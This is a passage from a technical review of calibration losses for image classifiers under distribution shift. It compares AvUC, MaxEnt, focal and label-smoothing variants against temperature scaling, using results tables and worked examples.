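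The lung classifier estimated the risk of cancer within six years. To simulate shift, Fisch and colleagues randomly changed how much each of 33 hospitals contributed to the data, then tested on 1,337 scans from another hospital. Accepting only confident predictions disproportionately excluded patients who developed cancer, since most confident predictions were of low risk. The trained selector rejected fewer of these patients, and the predictions it accepted had a distribution of confidence closer to that of the whole group.

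The method has a narrower aim than the other penalties, because it leaves the confidence of every accepted prediction unchanged and gives no usable confidence for the rest. Fisch and colleagues also set the acceptance threshold on unlabelled test images, which a user would not have before a shift occurs. The gains depend on designing perturbations for each task that resemble the real shift. Image perturbations don't apply to text, or necessarily even to other image tasks.

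## Corrupted images

In most tests of calibration losses under shift, researchers train a network on clean images, then measure its ECE on artificially corrupted ones, such as those in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. The network is usually overconfident on the corrupted images because corruption lowers accuracy faster than it lowers confidence. A training loss can reduce this overconfidence by making confidence fall further on corrupted images or by lowering confidence on every image. Either change lowers ECE on the corrupted images, but only the first makes confidence a better guide to how much corruption has reduced accuracy.

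### How a uniform cut in confidence lowers ECE

If a network is overconfident in every bin, the absolute values in the ECE formula have no effect, and the sum reduces to a simple difference:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\big) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

If every bin stays overconfident, lowering every confidence by 2 percentage points lowers ECE by the same amount. The reduction need not depend on the images.

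Suppose two networks both have 95% accuracy on clean images and 75% on corrupted ones. Network A is overconfident in every bin on both sets. Network B is underconfident in every bin on clean images and overconfident in every bin on corrupted ones.

| Images | Accuracy | Mean confidence, A | Mean confidence, B | ECE, A | ECE, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 4% | 4% |
| Corrupted | 75% | 0.93 | 0.85 | 18% | 10% |

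On clean images, network A is overconfident and network B is underconfident by the same amount. Under corruption, B has a much lower ECE, but only because its confidence started 8 points lower. Both networks lose 6 points of confidence while their accuracy falls by 20 points, so B's confidence responds to the corruption no better than A's.

If the pattern continues until accuracy falls to 55%, mean confidence is 0.87 for A and 0.79 for B, and their ECEs are 32% and 24%. B's ECE is still 8 points lower, but that gap is now 25% of A's ECE, down from 44%. A loss that only lowers confidence should therefore help most, in relative terms, under moderate corruption. It should also tend to leave the network underconfident on clean images, and the network's ECE should still grow with severity once it becomes overconfident.

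Temperature scaling lowers some confidences more than others. In a two-class problem, a temperature of 2 lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.91, a cut of 8 points, and a confidence of 0.93 to 0.78, a cut of about 15 points. A single temperature can therefore make mean confidence fall faster under corruption, although it adds no information about the images.

This suggests that a fair test of a new loss would compare its network on corrupted images with one trained with cross-entropy, after setting the latter's temperature so that both have the same mean confidence on clean images. Ordinary temperature scaling is a weaker control because it minimizes cross-entropy on clean data, while a new loss may push confidence well below the level that produces. None of the four corruption studies discussed here ran the matched test, though each includes a comparison that partly approximates it.

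### AvUC, with and without a Bayesian network

Krishnan and Tickoo tested AvUC, their penalty on predictions that are wrong but certain or right but uncertain, on images with 16 types of corruption at 5 severities. They used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Most of their experiments used Bayesian networks, but they also added the penalty to an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they fitted a single temperature to a plain network by minimising AvUC on held-out data. The table shows ECE in percent, averaged over the types of corruption.

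| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.6 | 9.8 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 23.6 | 31.5 |
| Temperature fitted with AvUC | 2.1 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 11.8 | 15.0 | 27.7 |
| Trained with AvUC | 3.4 | 5.7 | 8.4 | 11.4 | 14.3 | 23.2 |

Training with AvUC and adjusting the temperature both cut ECE at every severity. Adjusting the temperature was slightly better up to severity 2 and less than a point worse at severities 3 and 4. The trained network had a clear lead only at severity 5, where its ECE was 4.5 points lower. Even that lead depends on how the temperature is chosen. Elsewhere in the paper, ordinary temperature scaling, fitted with cross-entropy, gives the same plain network a mean ECE of 19.9% at severity 5, lower than the 23.2% from training with AvUC.

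The Bayesian networks did considerably better. To make a prediction, each one draws 128 sets of weights from its learned distribution and averages the resulting probabilities. The average is less confident when the draws disagree, much as in an ensemble. These are the mean results at severity 5.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, ECE (%) | CIFAR-10-C, Brier | ImageNet-C, ECE (%) | ImageNet-C, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
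| Cross-entropy | 31.5 | 0.785 | 19.4 | 0.964 |
| Cross-entropy, temperature scaling | 19.9 | 0.697 | 16.0 | 0.945 |
| Ensemble | 16.1 | 0.639 | 8.8 | 0.888 |
| Bayesian | 23.9 | 0.702 | 11.9 | 0.922 |
| Bayesian, temperature fitted with AvUC | 15.9 | 0.657 | 8.0 | 0.914 |
| Bayesian, trained with AvUC | 13.7 | 0.646 | 5.4 | 0.900 |

Adding AvUC to Bayesian training lowered ECE by 10.2 points on CIFAR-10-C and 6.5 points on ImageNet-C. Fitting a single temperature to the already trained Bayesian network achieved 8.0 and 3.9 points of that reduction, so most of the gain did not require new training, although a sizeable part did on ImageNet-C. Ensembles had higher ECE than the AvUC-trained network but a better mean Brier score on both datasets.

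Krishnan and Tickoo also calculated the rank correlation between ECE and severity across the clean set and the five severities. The correlation is 1 if ECE rises at every step. It was 1.0 for plain networks on both datasets. For Bayesian networks trained with AvUC, it was 0.71 on CIFAR-10 and 0.31 on ImageNet. They interpret the lower values as robustness to shift.

A network that starts out underconfident can also get a low correlation. If its mean confidence minus accuracy rises by 3 points at every step, from −6 to +9, and all bins are off in the same direction at each step, ECE is 6, 3, 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the rank correlation is only 0.44. If the difference started at zero and rose at the same rate, the correlation would be 1.

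Later work casts doubt on AvUC outside Bayesian training, beginning with the gradient flaw that Karandikar and colleagues found. In *MaxEnt Loss*, Neo, Winkler and Chen (2024) trained ordinary ResNet-18s with AvUC. Average ECE was higher than with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10-C (17.8% against 14.5%) and CIFAR-100-C (25.4% against 10.2%), but lower on the corrupted version of Tiny-ImageNet (11.3% against 15.7%). The improvement that Krishnan and Tickoo saw in an ordinary network therefore seems to depend on the set-up.

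### Why the best losses on clean images fell behind

Karandikar and colleagues compared more losses than the AvUC study did. They trained Wide-ResNets with cross-entropy or focal loss, either alone or with one of three penalties: MMCE, soft-binned ECE or soft AvUC. They tested the networks at every severity of CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. As a group, the networks trained with calibration losses had lower ECE on these sets than the network trained with cross-entropy alone, even when that network had temperature scaling.

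Soft-binned ECE and soft AvUC gave the best results on clean CIFAR-100 when added to focal loss, but they fell behind on corrupted images. Focal loss with an MMCE penalty had the lowest ECEs in the group under corruption.

A difference in overall confidence would explain much of this reversal. Focal loss alone left the network underconfident on clean CIFAR-100. The soft penalties corrected this underconfidence, which would otherwise have offset some of the overconfidence under corruption. On clean CIFAR-10, cross-entropy and focal loss had almost the same ECE, 5.6% and 5.5%, yet focal loss did much better on the corrupted images. If focal loss was also underconfident on the clean images, the two networks would closely resemble A and B in the invented example.

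Underconfidence does not explain every improvement over temperature scaling. Adding MMCE to cross-entropy left the network somewhat overconfident on clean CIFAR-100, with an ECE close to that of the temperature-scaled network, but it was still among the losses that did better than temperature scaling under corruption. The penalty may have made confidence respond more to corruption, but it is hard to be sure without the mean confidences.

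The same study isolates the effect of confidence level more cleanly by comparing two versions of each trained network that differ only in whether the temperature was fitted with cross-entropy or soft-binned ECE. Under corruption, the version fitted with soft-binned ECE had lower ECE in most cases, and its advantage was similar at every severity, as one would expect from a roughly uniform cut in confidence. Changing the temperature alone, without a new training loss, can therefore produce an improvement on CIFAR-C that persists as corruption becomes more severe.

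With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, soft AvUC had the lowest ECE, but the differences were small. Averaged over corruptions, cross-entropy alone and combined with each of the three penalties had ECEs of roughly 9% to 10%, again computed with squared gaps, and all were within 2 points of one another. About 59% of these models' predictions were wrong. Soft AvUC led cross-entropy by 1.5 points on clean ImageNet, so its absolute lead can have grown only slightly under corruption, if at all. This comparison also left out temperature scaling.

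Karandikar and colleagues concluded that training for calibration generally helps under shift, but they could not recommend any one loss because different losses did best on different datasets.

### MaxEnt loss

Neo and colleagues designed their loss with shifted data in mind. Their argument is that no one can know in advance what a shift will look like, so a network should fall back on what the training set does reveal, such as how common each class is. They start from focal loss, which already favours spread-out predictions, and add constraints on the average of the predicted distribution. In the simplest version, they number the classes $k$ and use the loss

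$$\text{focal loss} + \lambda\Big[\Big(\sum_k k\,p_k - \mu_G\Big) + \Big(\sum_k k\,p_k - \mu_y\Big)\Big]$$

The sum $\sum_k k\,p_k$ is the average class number under the network's prediction. The global target $\mu_G$ is the average class number in the training set, and the local target $\mu_y$ is the example's class number. A root-finding algorithm computes $\lambda$ before training, so users don't have to tune it. A second version constrains the variance instead of the mean, and a third constrains both.

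CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, numbered 0 to 9, so the average class number is 4.5. "Cat" is number 3. A prediction that gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest equally has an average class number of 3.17. The local constraint favours moving this average towards 3, and the global one favours moving it towards 4.5, the average for a uniform prediction. As printed, the two targets are constants with no effect on the gradient, so they can matter only if training penalises the size of each deviation. The numbering is also arbitrary. The local constraint treats probability wrongly given to class 4 as a smaller deviation than the same probability given to class 9, although a cat may look no more like class 4 than class 9.

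Neo and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on the CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50s on Tiny-ImageNet, with three random seeds and no temperature scaling. They tested the networks on 19 types of corruption. The table gives average ECE, with accuracy in brackets, both in percent.

| Loss | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse focal | 16.4 (77.9) | 13.1 (52.8) | 16.3 (26.4) |
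| Cross-entropy | 14.5 (77.9) | 10.2 (52.5) | 15.7 (25.2) |
| Focal | 9.3 (77.8) | 8.8 (52.8) | 13.9 (24.4) |
| Soft AvUC | 10.7 (72.3) | 11.7 (47.7) | 10.8 (21.8) |
| MaxEnt, mean | 8.7 (77.1) | 6.3 (52.7) | 10.2 (22.0) |
| MaxEnt, variance | 8.9 (76.8) | 8.6 (51.7) | 9.4 (21.2) |
| MaxEnt, both | 11.5 (76.6) | 7.3 (52.2) | 10.5 (22.6) |

The first three rows fit the uniform-cut argument well. Inverse focal loss raises confidence relative to cross-entropy, and focal loss lowers it. On all three datasets, ECE under corruption is highest with inverse focal loss, lower with cross-entropy and lowest with focal loss, while accuracy on the CIFAR sets hardly changes.

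MaxEnt loss with the mean constraint had a lower ECE than focal loss on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10-C, focal loss alone accounts for 5.2 points of MaxEnt's 5.8-point gain over cross-entropy. On the other two datasets, the constraints account for more than half of the gain. Accuracy was roughly maintained on the CIFAR sets, but on Tiny-ImageNet-C the three versions of MaxEnt loss were 2.6 to 4 points less accurate than cross-entropy, although the paper describes the improvement as coming without a loss of accuracy. In these averages, soft AvUC is ahead of focal loss only on Tiny-ImageNet-C, although the paper's text puts it ahead under shift without that restriction.

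Some of the gain clearly comes from lower confidence. With only the global constraints, the networks were underconfident at low severities of CIFAR-10-C, and adding the local constraints largely corrected this. Neo and colleagues also found that losses other than AvUC and soft AvUC tended to have lower ECE on corrupted images when they produced smaller activations in the layer before the logits. Smaller activations generally lead to smaller logits and therefore lower confidence.

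They then combined MaxEnt loss with temperature scaling, choosing among temperatures of 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2. All four lower confidence, so they would make a network that was already underconfident on validation data even more underconfident. On CIFAR-10-C, temperature scaling cut ECE by about 2 points for each version of the loss. On CIFAR-100-C, it raised ECE from 6.3% to 11.1% for the mean version and from 7.3% to 12.3% for the combined one, presumably because those networks had little overconfidence left to remove. Adding light label smoothing, with a strength of 0.01, also raised ECE on CIFAR-100-C, to between 13% and 16.2% across all three versions.

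These results show that the same further reduction in confidence can help on one dataset and hurt on another. Neo and colleagues did not report how the same temperatures affected the cross-entropy network, a comparison that would have shown how much of MaxEnt's advantage lowering confidence alone could reproduce.

### Smoothing fragile examples more

The evidence so far doesn't show whether a loss can do better by lowering confidence more on some examples than on others. Qin, Wang and colleagues come closest to testing this in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2021). To measure how easily an attacker could change a network's answer, they found the smallest alteration to each image that flips the predicted class. Images that need only a tiny alteration lie close to the boundary between two classes, so the network should be unsure about them.

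Qin and colleagues sorted the clean test images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet into ten equal groups by how much an image had to be altered to change the model's prediction. Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. The gap was generally largest in the more fragile groups, although the most fragile ImageNet group was relatively well calibrated. The images that needed the largest alterations had an ECE close to zero.

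Their method, AR-AdaLS, therefore gives fragile examples more label smoothing. It has three steps:

1. Attack the training and validation images, using a plain network trained beforehand, and sort each set into ten equal groups by fragility.
2. Begin training with ordinary one-hot labels.
3. After each epoch, compare confidence and accuracy in each validation group, and adjust the target probability of the correct class in the matching training group.

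For group $r$, the update is

$$t_r \leftarrow t_r - \eta\,(C_r - A_r)$$

where $t_r$ is the target, $C_r$ and $A_r$ are the validation confidence and accuracy, and $\eta$ is a small step size. With a step size of 0.005, a group with a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.70 has its target lowered by 0.001 in that epoch. Sorting the training images by confidence would not work, because an overfitted network is close to 100% confident about nearly all of them.

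A simpler version, AdaLS, uses the same update with all the images in one group, so every example gets the same smoothing. Comparing the two isolates the effect of targeting fairly well, because both adjust the labels until mean confidence matches accuracy on clean validation images and so should end up with about the same mean confidence. The table shows ECE in percent, averaged over types and severities of corruption.

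| Method | CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-29 | ImageNet-C, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Label smoothing, tuned on clean data | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| AdaLS, uniform | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| AR-AdaLS, targeted | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Ensemble of five plain networks | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| AR-AdaLS applied to an ensemble | 4.4 | 4.0 |

Uniform smoothing accounts for about 70% of the improvement on both datasets. Targeting adds a further 3.2 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.1 on ImageNet-C. Qin and colleagues explain the further gain by treating fragile training images as outliers. A network that learns to be less confident about them should also be less confident about corrupted images, which are unusual too. This is some of the best evidence that a training loss can do more than lower confidence uniformly, though it would be stronger if the paper also reported mean confidence.

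The advantage over temperature scaling is much less clear. Qin and colleagues compared them under corruption only on CIFAR-100, using a Wide-ResNet. Its accuracy was about 79% on clean images and 52% on corrupted ones, regardless of method.

| Method | Clean CIFAR-100, ECE (%) | CIFAR-100-C, ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.1 | 18.2 |
| Label smoothing | 2.8 | 16.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.3 | 14.0 |
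| AR-AdaLS, one attack before training | 2.6 | 14.2 |
| AR-AdaLS, attacks repeated during training | 2.3 | 13.2 |

Label smoothing was better calibrated than temperature scaling on clean images but worse on corrupted ones, so clean ECE was a poor predictor of which would be better calibrated under corruption. Standard AR-AdaLS was calibrated about as well as temperature scaling on corrupted images. A version that repeats the attacks as the network changes needs more compute and was 0.8 points better, but its ECE still rose almost sixfold from clean to corrupted images.

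Combining ensembles with label smoothing can also lower confidence too much. Averaging several networks lowers confidence wherever they disagree, which helps when each one is overconfident. On ImageNet-C, an ensemble of five plain networks had an ECE of 4.2%, while ensembles of networks individually trained with smoothing had ECEs of 4.7% to 5.1%. The smoothed ensembles did well at the highest severities but were underconfident on clean images. Qin and colleagues avoided this underconfidence by setting the smoothing according to the confidence of the whole ensemble, which gave the lowest ECE on both datasets.

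### Newer losses without corruption tests

Some of the newest calibration losses have no published test on corrupted images. Bahavan and colleagues list only uncorrupted benchmarks for FedLAS, their 2026 method of adjusting label smoothing for each example: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and two high-resolution datasets of closely related classes.

In *Socrates Loss*, Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) tested their loss only on clean images and call its robustness to shift an open question. Socrates Loss gives the network one extra output, an "unknown" class, and combines focal loss with a reward for assigning probability to that class. The reward's weight is the probability of the leading wrong class minus that of the unknown class, or zero if the difference is negative. If the leading wrong class has 0.30 and the unknown class has 0.10, the weight is 0.20. The loss also softens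 each example's target over time by mixing in the network's earlier predictions.

On clean data, Socrates Loss gave similar results to cross-entropy with temperature scaling, a much simpler method. For a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-100, ECE was 3.5% with Socrates Loss and 3.0% with temperature scaling, compared with 13.2% for cross-entropy alone. For a ResNet-110, both methods gave 2.9%. Socrates Loss did better on Food-101, a set of food photographs (0.8% against 2.3%), but worse on images of house numbers (2.5% against 1.6%).

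Socrates Loss also left some networks underconfident, including a Vision Transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 by Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues, which had an ECE of 5.3%. Such a network could look well calibrated under mild corruption for the same reason as network B. Separating that effect from a real response to corruption would require a comparison with a cross-entropy network whose confidence had been lowered to match. Ordinary temperature scaling might not reliably remove the underconfidence, since it raised the ECE of Socrates Loss in all seven settings, for example from 0.8% to 7.3% on Food-101. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues attribute this to temperature scaling being designed for overconfident networks. That explanation seems incomplete, because a temperature below 1 raises confidence and a temperature of 1 leaves it unchanged.

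## Natural shifts in images, with and without recalibration

On corrupted images, much of the benefit of calibration losses seems to come from a general cut in confidence. A natural shift tests whether the losses also help when the images come from a new source. Applying the same post-hoc calibration to every network then tests whether a loss provides any benefit that correction after training cannot. Roschewitz and colleagues ran both tests on eight classification tasks in 2025.

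| Task | Classes | Training images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 | Photographs of animals | Other subtypes of the same animals |
| Entity30 | 30 | Photographs of animals and objects | Other subtypes of the same classes |
| iCam | 182 | Wildlife camera photographs | Other locations |
| DomainNet | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches, quick drawings |
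| Camelyon | 2 | Tissue slides from three hospitals | Two other hospitals |
| CXR | 2 | Chest X-rays from one database | Another database |
| RETINA | 5 | Photographs of the retina | Two datasets from other countries |
| EMBED | 4 | Mammograms from one scanner | Five other scanners, and another image type |

In four of the tasks (iCam, DomainNet, CXR and RETINA), the class frequencies change as well as the images.

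For each task, they trained six architectures from scratch with each of five losses, giving 240 networks in total. The losses were cross-entropy, label smoothing, an entropy penalty, label smoothing combined with the entropy penalty, and focal loss. They fine-tuned another 180 networks from foundation models, large networks that other groups had already trained on broad collections of images. They then paired each loss with each of ten post-hoc methods, including temperature scaling and isotonic regression.

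Every task used the same smoothing and entropy penalty strengths, because a user cannot tune a loss on shifted data that do not exist yet. However, with smoothing of 0.05 and an entropy penalty of 0.1, the combined loss is lowest at a confidence of about 0.96 for two classes and about 0.86 for 345, so the same settings lower confidence much more on DomainNet than on chest X-rays.

### Before recalibration

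Without post-hoc calibration, the combination of smoothing and the entropy penalty did best on shifted images. Among networks trained from scratch, it had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Smoothing alone and the penalty alone were less consistent.

Focal loss therefore had the lowest ECE on at most one task and the lowest Brier score on at most two. Despite its strong results on CIFAR, it was not the best loss for natural shifts.

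Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy of each class, was similar for all five losses. So the combined loss probably has better Brier scores because of better calibration rather than more accurate classification.

The combination also reduces confidence more than either of its parts does, so a uniform reduction in confidence could explain its lead. Such a reduction should worsen calibration on in-distribution data wherever the network was not very overconfident to begin with. Roschewitz and colleagues found this kind of trade-off on Living17, Entity30, RETINA, Camelyon and CXR, where the combinations of loss and post-hoc method with lower ECE on shifted images tended to have higher ECE on in-distribution ones.

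### After recalibration

No calibration loss consistently beat cross-entropy on shifted images once every network had the same post-hoc calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues compared the losses using a rank test across tasks and architectures, and found no significant difference between them for nearly all the post-hoc methods. The test is conservative because it compares dozens of combinations at once, so it may have missed small differences. They say users who recalibrate do not need a calibration loss, and advise those who cannot recalibrate to combine label smoothing with the entropy penalty.

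This result is expected if the losses mainly lower confidence, because post-hoc calibration on in-distribution data removes any underconfidence that offset overconfidence on shifted images.

### Adding a few unrelated images

The choice of calibration data mattered more than the choice of loss. In 2024, Kim and Kwon proposed an energy-based method that gives each image its own temperature. It summarises an image's logits in one number, the energy, and compares it with the energies of images the network classified correctly and incorrectly. The method also uses a set of OOD inputs, here photographs of textures, which it groups with the misclassified images. Roschewitz and colleagues suspected that these extra images explained the method's success, so they used them to calibrate the simpler methods too.

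For temperature scaling, this takes three steps:

1. Add texture photographs to the validation set, about a tenth as many as there are validation images.
2. Give each one a uniform target, so that every class has a probability of $1/K$.
3. Fit one temperature by minimising cross-entropy over both sets.

With a uniform target, cross-entropy always falls as the temperature rises, so the added images can only push the fitted temperature up. Suppose a two-class network has the same gap between its logits on every image and is right on 90% of the validation set. Ordinary temperature scaling sets its confidence to 0.90. With the added images, the best confidence is $(0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.5)/1.1$, or about 0.86. The network is then underconfident by about 4 points on in-distribution data, which leaves some margin for a fall in accuracy.

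Across all eight tasks and all five losses, the post-hoc methods with added images had the best calibration under shift, and their advantage over the same methods without those images was statistically significant. The methods with added images did not differ significantly from one another, and plain temperature scaling did at least as well as the energy-based method. Whether the textures resembled the task images did not matter much. They are fairly close to the photographs in Living17 and far from medical scans, but they helped with both. The drawback was again on in-distribution data, where ECE sometimes rose substantially.

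This comparison comes close to the control that the tests on corrupted images lacked, because raising a cross-entropy network's temperature only lowers its confidence. Under shift, the uncorrected networks trained with smoothing and the entropy penalty were not significantly different from networks with any of these post-hoc methods. Roschewitz and colleagues did not match mean confidence exactly, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that a higher temperature can reproduce most of what the combined loss achieves.

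Adjusting the temperature for each image did not reliably help in these experiments. Besides the energy-based method, Roschewitz and colleagues tried density-aware calibration, which uses an image's distance from its nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. It helped a lot on the mammograms, made some results worse on the tissue slides, and changed little on Living17, Entity30 and the chest X-rays.

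An older way to raise the temperature is to fit it on validation images with added noise. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) used ten levels of random noise, from none to enough that the network could only guess, and then fitted standard post-hoc calibration methods on the noisy images. They tested 11 networks on rotated, sheared and corrupted images. For a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, mean ECE was 0.323 without recalibration, 0.158 with ordinary temperature scaling and 0.053 with a temperature fitted on the noisy images.

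Fitting the temperature on noisy images worked better than ordinary temperature scaling for nine of the 11 networks. For an ImageNet VGG-19, it worked worse, with an ECE of 0.093 compared with 0.045 for ordinary temperature scaling. That network's ECE was only 0.057 before any correction, so it had little overconfidence to remove, and the higher temperature may have overcorrected.

### Foundation models and ensembles

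The main findings held for networks fine-tuned from foundation models. These networks were better calibrated under shift from the start, which Roschewitz and colleagues attribute to pretraining rather than their size. The combined loss again gave the best uncorrected calibration on most tasks, and recalibrating with texture images still improved calibration. Temperature scaling with texture images gave the best calibration, averaged over in-distribution and shifted data, on six of the eight tasks.

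Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles by averaging the predictions of three networks drawn at random from those they had trained. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single networks with every calibration method. But adding texture images to the calibration set, which had helped single networks under shift, often made the ensembles' calibration worse on shifted data, notably on RETINA, EMBED and Camelyon. The harm was greater on in-distribution data.

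The likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence wherever the members disagree, and it can never raise the ensemble's mean confidence above the members' average. Suppose three networks each have 80% accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.80, and their ensemble has 84% accuracy. The ensemble's mean confidence is at most 0.80, so it is underconfident by at least 4 points. This underconfidence is useful under a moderate shift, but also raising each member's temperature can lower confidence too much.

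The same arithmetic explains why the order of averaging and temperature scaling mattered. Temperature scaling after averaging removes the ensemble's underconfidence and gave better calibration on in-distribution data. ECE on shifted data was lower when each member was scaled first, which leaves the underconfidence in place. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging, without texture images.

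Without post-hoc calibration, ensembles of networks trained with label smoothing and the entropy penalty had lower ECE and Brier scores under shift than cross-entropy ensembles on all eight tasks. On five of those tasks, they had higher ECE on in-distribution data.

### When a calibration loss makes recalibration less effective

In the results so far, recalibration has only cancelled the benefit of a calibration loss, but it can also leave the network worse calibrated than one trained with plain cross-entropy. In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Wang, Feng and Zhang compared cross-entropy with label smoothing, focal loss and a penalty on the L1 norm of the logits. They trained ResNet-32s on three image datasets and a small convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, with five runs each, and tested only on in-distribution data. The table gives ECE in percent before and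 after temperature scaling.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | L1 penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.85 → 1.22 | 1.01 → 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 2.93 → 2.71 | 3.00 → 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 8.07 → 3.92 | 2.34 → 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 13.31 → 2.71 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

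Cross-entropy went from the highest ECE on all four datasets to the lowest on three, though its lead over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 was negligible. With histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the validation accuracy of its bin, cross-entropy had the lowest ECE on all four. Its lead also held when Wang and colleagues varied the validation set size.

Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each calibration loss by its ECE on the test data, which should favour these losses in the uncorrected scores. But they ignored accuracy when choosing, which counts against the losses. The chosen focal losses were strong, with a $\gamma$ of 5 on both CIFAR-100 and 20 Newsgroups, and accuracy fell from 64.6% to 60.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 72.9% to 59.2% on 20 Newsgroups.

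They attribute this to the losses erasing information about which examples are hard. For each training image, they recorded the epoch from which the network classified it correctly until the end of training. The later this epoch, the harder the image. In networks trained with cross-entropy, the largest logits covered a wide range and still partly separated images learned at different times. Label smoothing and the L1 penalty compressed the logits into a narrow range with little distinction between easy and hard images.

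Temperature scaling multiplies every logit by the same number, so it cannot restore differences in confidence that training has removed. For example, a network might correctly classify 98% of easy images and 73% of hard ones in a two-class task with equal numbers of each. The gap for each image is the difference between the network's two logits.

| Network | Gap, easy | Gap, hard | Confidence, easy | Confidence, hard | ECE |
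|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.8 | 2.0 | 0.9996 | 0.88 | 8.5% |
| Plain, $T = 2$ | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.73 | about 0 |
| Compressed | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 6.1% |

The compressed network is better calibrated at first, but it is underconfident on easy images and overconfident on hard ones. Any change in temperature that helps one group harms the other, and no temperature brings the network's ECE below 5.7%. The plain network's two gaps are each twice as large as they should be, so a temperature of 2 corrects both. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in real networks on CIFAR-10, where label smoothing and the L1 penalty left the least certain predictions overconfident even after temperature scaling.

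The problem remains even with the best possible temperature. Wang and colleagues also searched for the best temperature on the test data after every epoch. With label smoothing, even the lowest ECE achievable this way began to rise partway through training, at around epoch 10 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Stronger smoothing made it rise earlier and further. They conjecture that networks learn easy examples first, and that while the network is fitting the hard ones, the loss keeps holding down confidence on the easy ones until the two are difficult to distinguish.

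Another of their experiments is relevant to shift, although they left shifted data to future work. They trained networks on between 3,000 and 40,000 images from CIFAR-10 and looked for the best strength of each loss. The best strength fell as the amount of data grew and accuracy rose. They conclude that the losses work by matching mean confidence to one particular level of accuracy. A natural shift lowers accuracy, so the strength that suits the in-distribution data will usually be too weak for the shifted data, and a strength that suits the shifted data will be too strong for the in-distribution data. Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off.

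### Inverse focal loss

If holding down confidence destroys useful information, raising it might preserve more. Wang and colleagues tested this with inverse focal loss, $-(1+p)^\gamma \log p$, which Ghosh and colleagues later built into AdaFocal for underconfident bins. Compared with cross-entropy, it multiplies an example's gradient by

$$(1+p)^\gamma + \gamma p(1+p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

At $\gamma = 3$, this factor is 0.50 for a hard example with $p = 0.1$ and 5.8 for a confident one with $p = 0.9$. For ordinary focal loss, the factors are 1.29 and 0.004. Inverse focal loss therefore keeps enlarging the logits of examples the network already classifies well.

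As expected, inverse focal loss usually gave higher ECE than cross-entropy before recalibration. After temperature scaling, it gave lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Cross-entropy did well on the easier SVHN, and ordinary focal loss with a $\gamma$ of 1 was best on 20 Newsgroups, which has the fewest training examples. With histogram binning, inverse focal loss was better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 but worse on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

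The best loss before recalibration may not be the best one after it, but there is no general rule that more overconfidence is better. Inverse focal loss is risky without recalibration, as shown by its poor results in the corruption tests by Neo and colleagues.

### Gains that outlast recalibration

Wang and colleagues' results conflict with some other findings on focal loss. On CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling, they found a lower ECE with cross-entropy (1.35%) than with focal loss (2.14%), whereas Komisarenko and Kull found a lower ECE with focal loss (1.28%) than with cross-entropy (3.01%). The two studies differ more in their cross-entropy results than in their focal loss results. Komisarenko and Kull used a larger ResNet-50, whose overconfidence a single temperature could only partly correct, and a milder $\gamma$ of 3, which avoided a loss of several points of accuracy. Focal loss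 seems to help more when temperature scaling leaves a sizeable calibration error.

In a more recent comparison, from October 2026, Horowitz and Gal chose every method's settings by validation cross-entropy. Temperature scaling removed most of the differences in ECE between training methods. On CIFAR, the spread was 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points before scaling, depending on the setting, and 0.5 to 1.1 points after it. Test cross-entropy after scaling (lower is better) shows the remaining differences.

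| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | MMCE | Soft AvUC | Neighborhood Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.186 | 0.181 | 0.203 | 0.186 | 0.170 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 0.158 | 0.157 | 0.178 | 0.164 | 0.157 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.849 | 0.845 | 0.863 | 0.848 | 0.794 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 0.807 | 0.768 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.761 |
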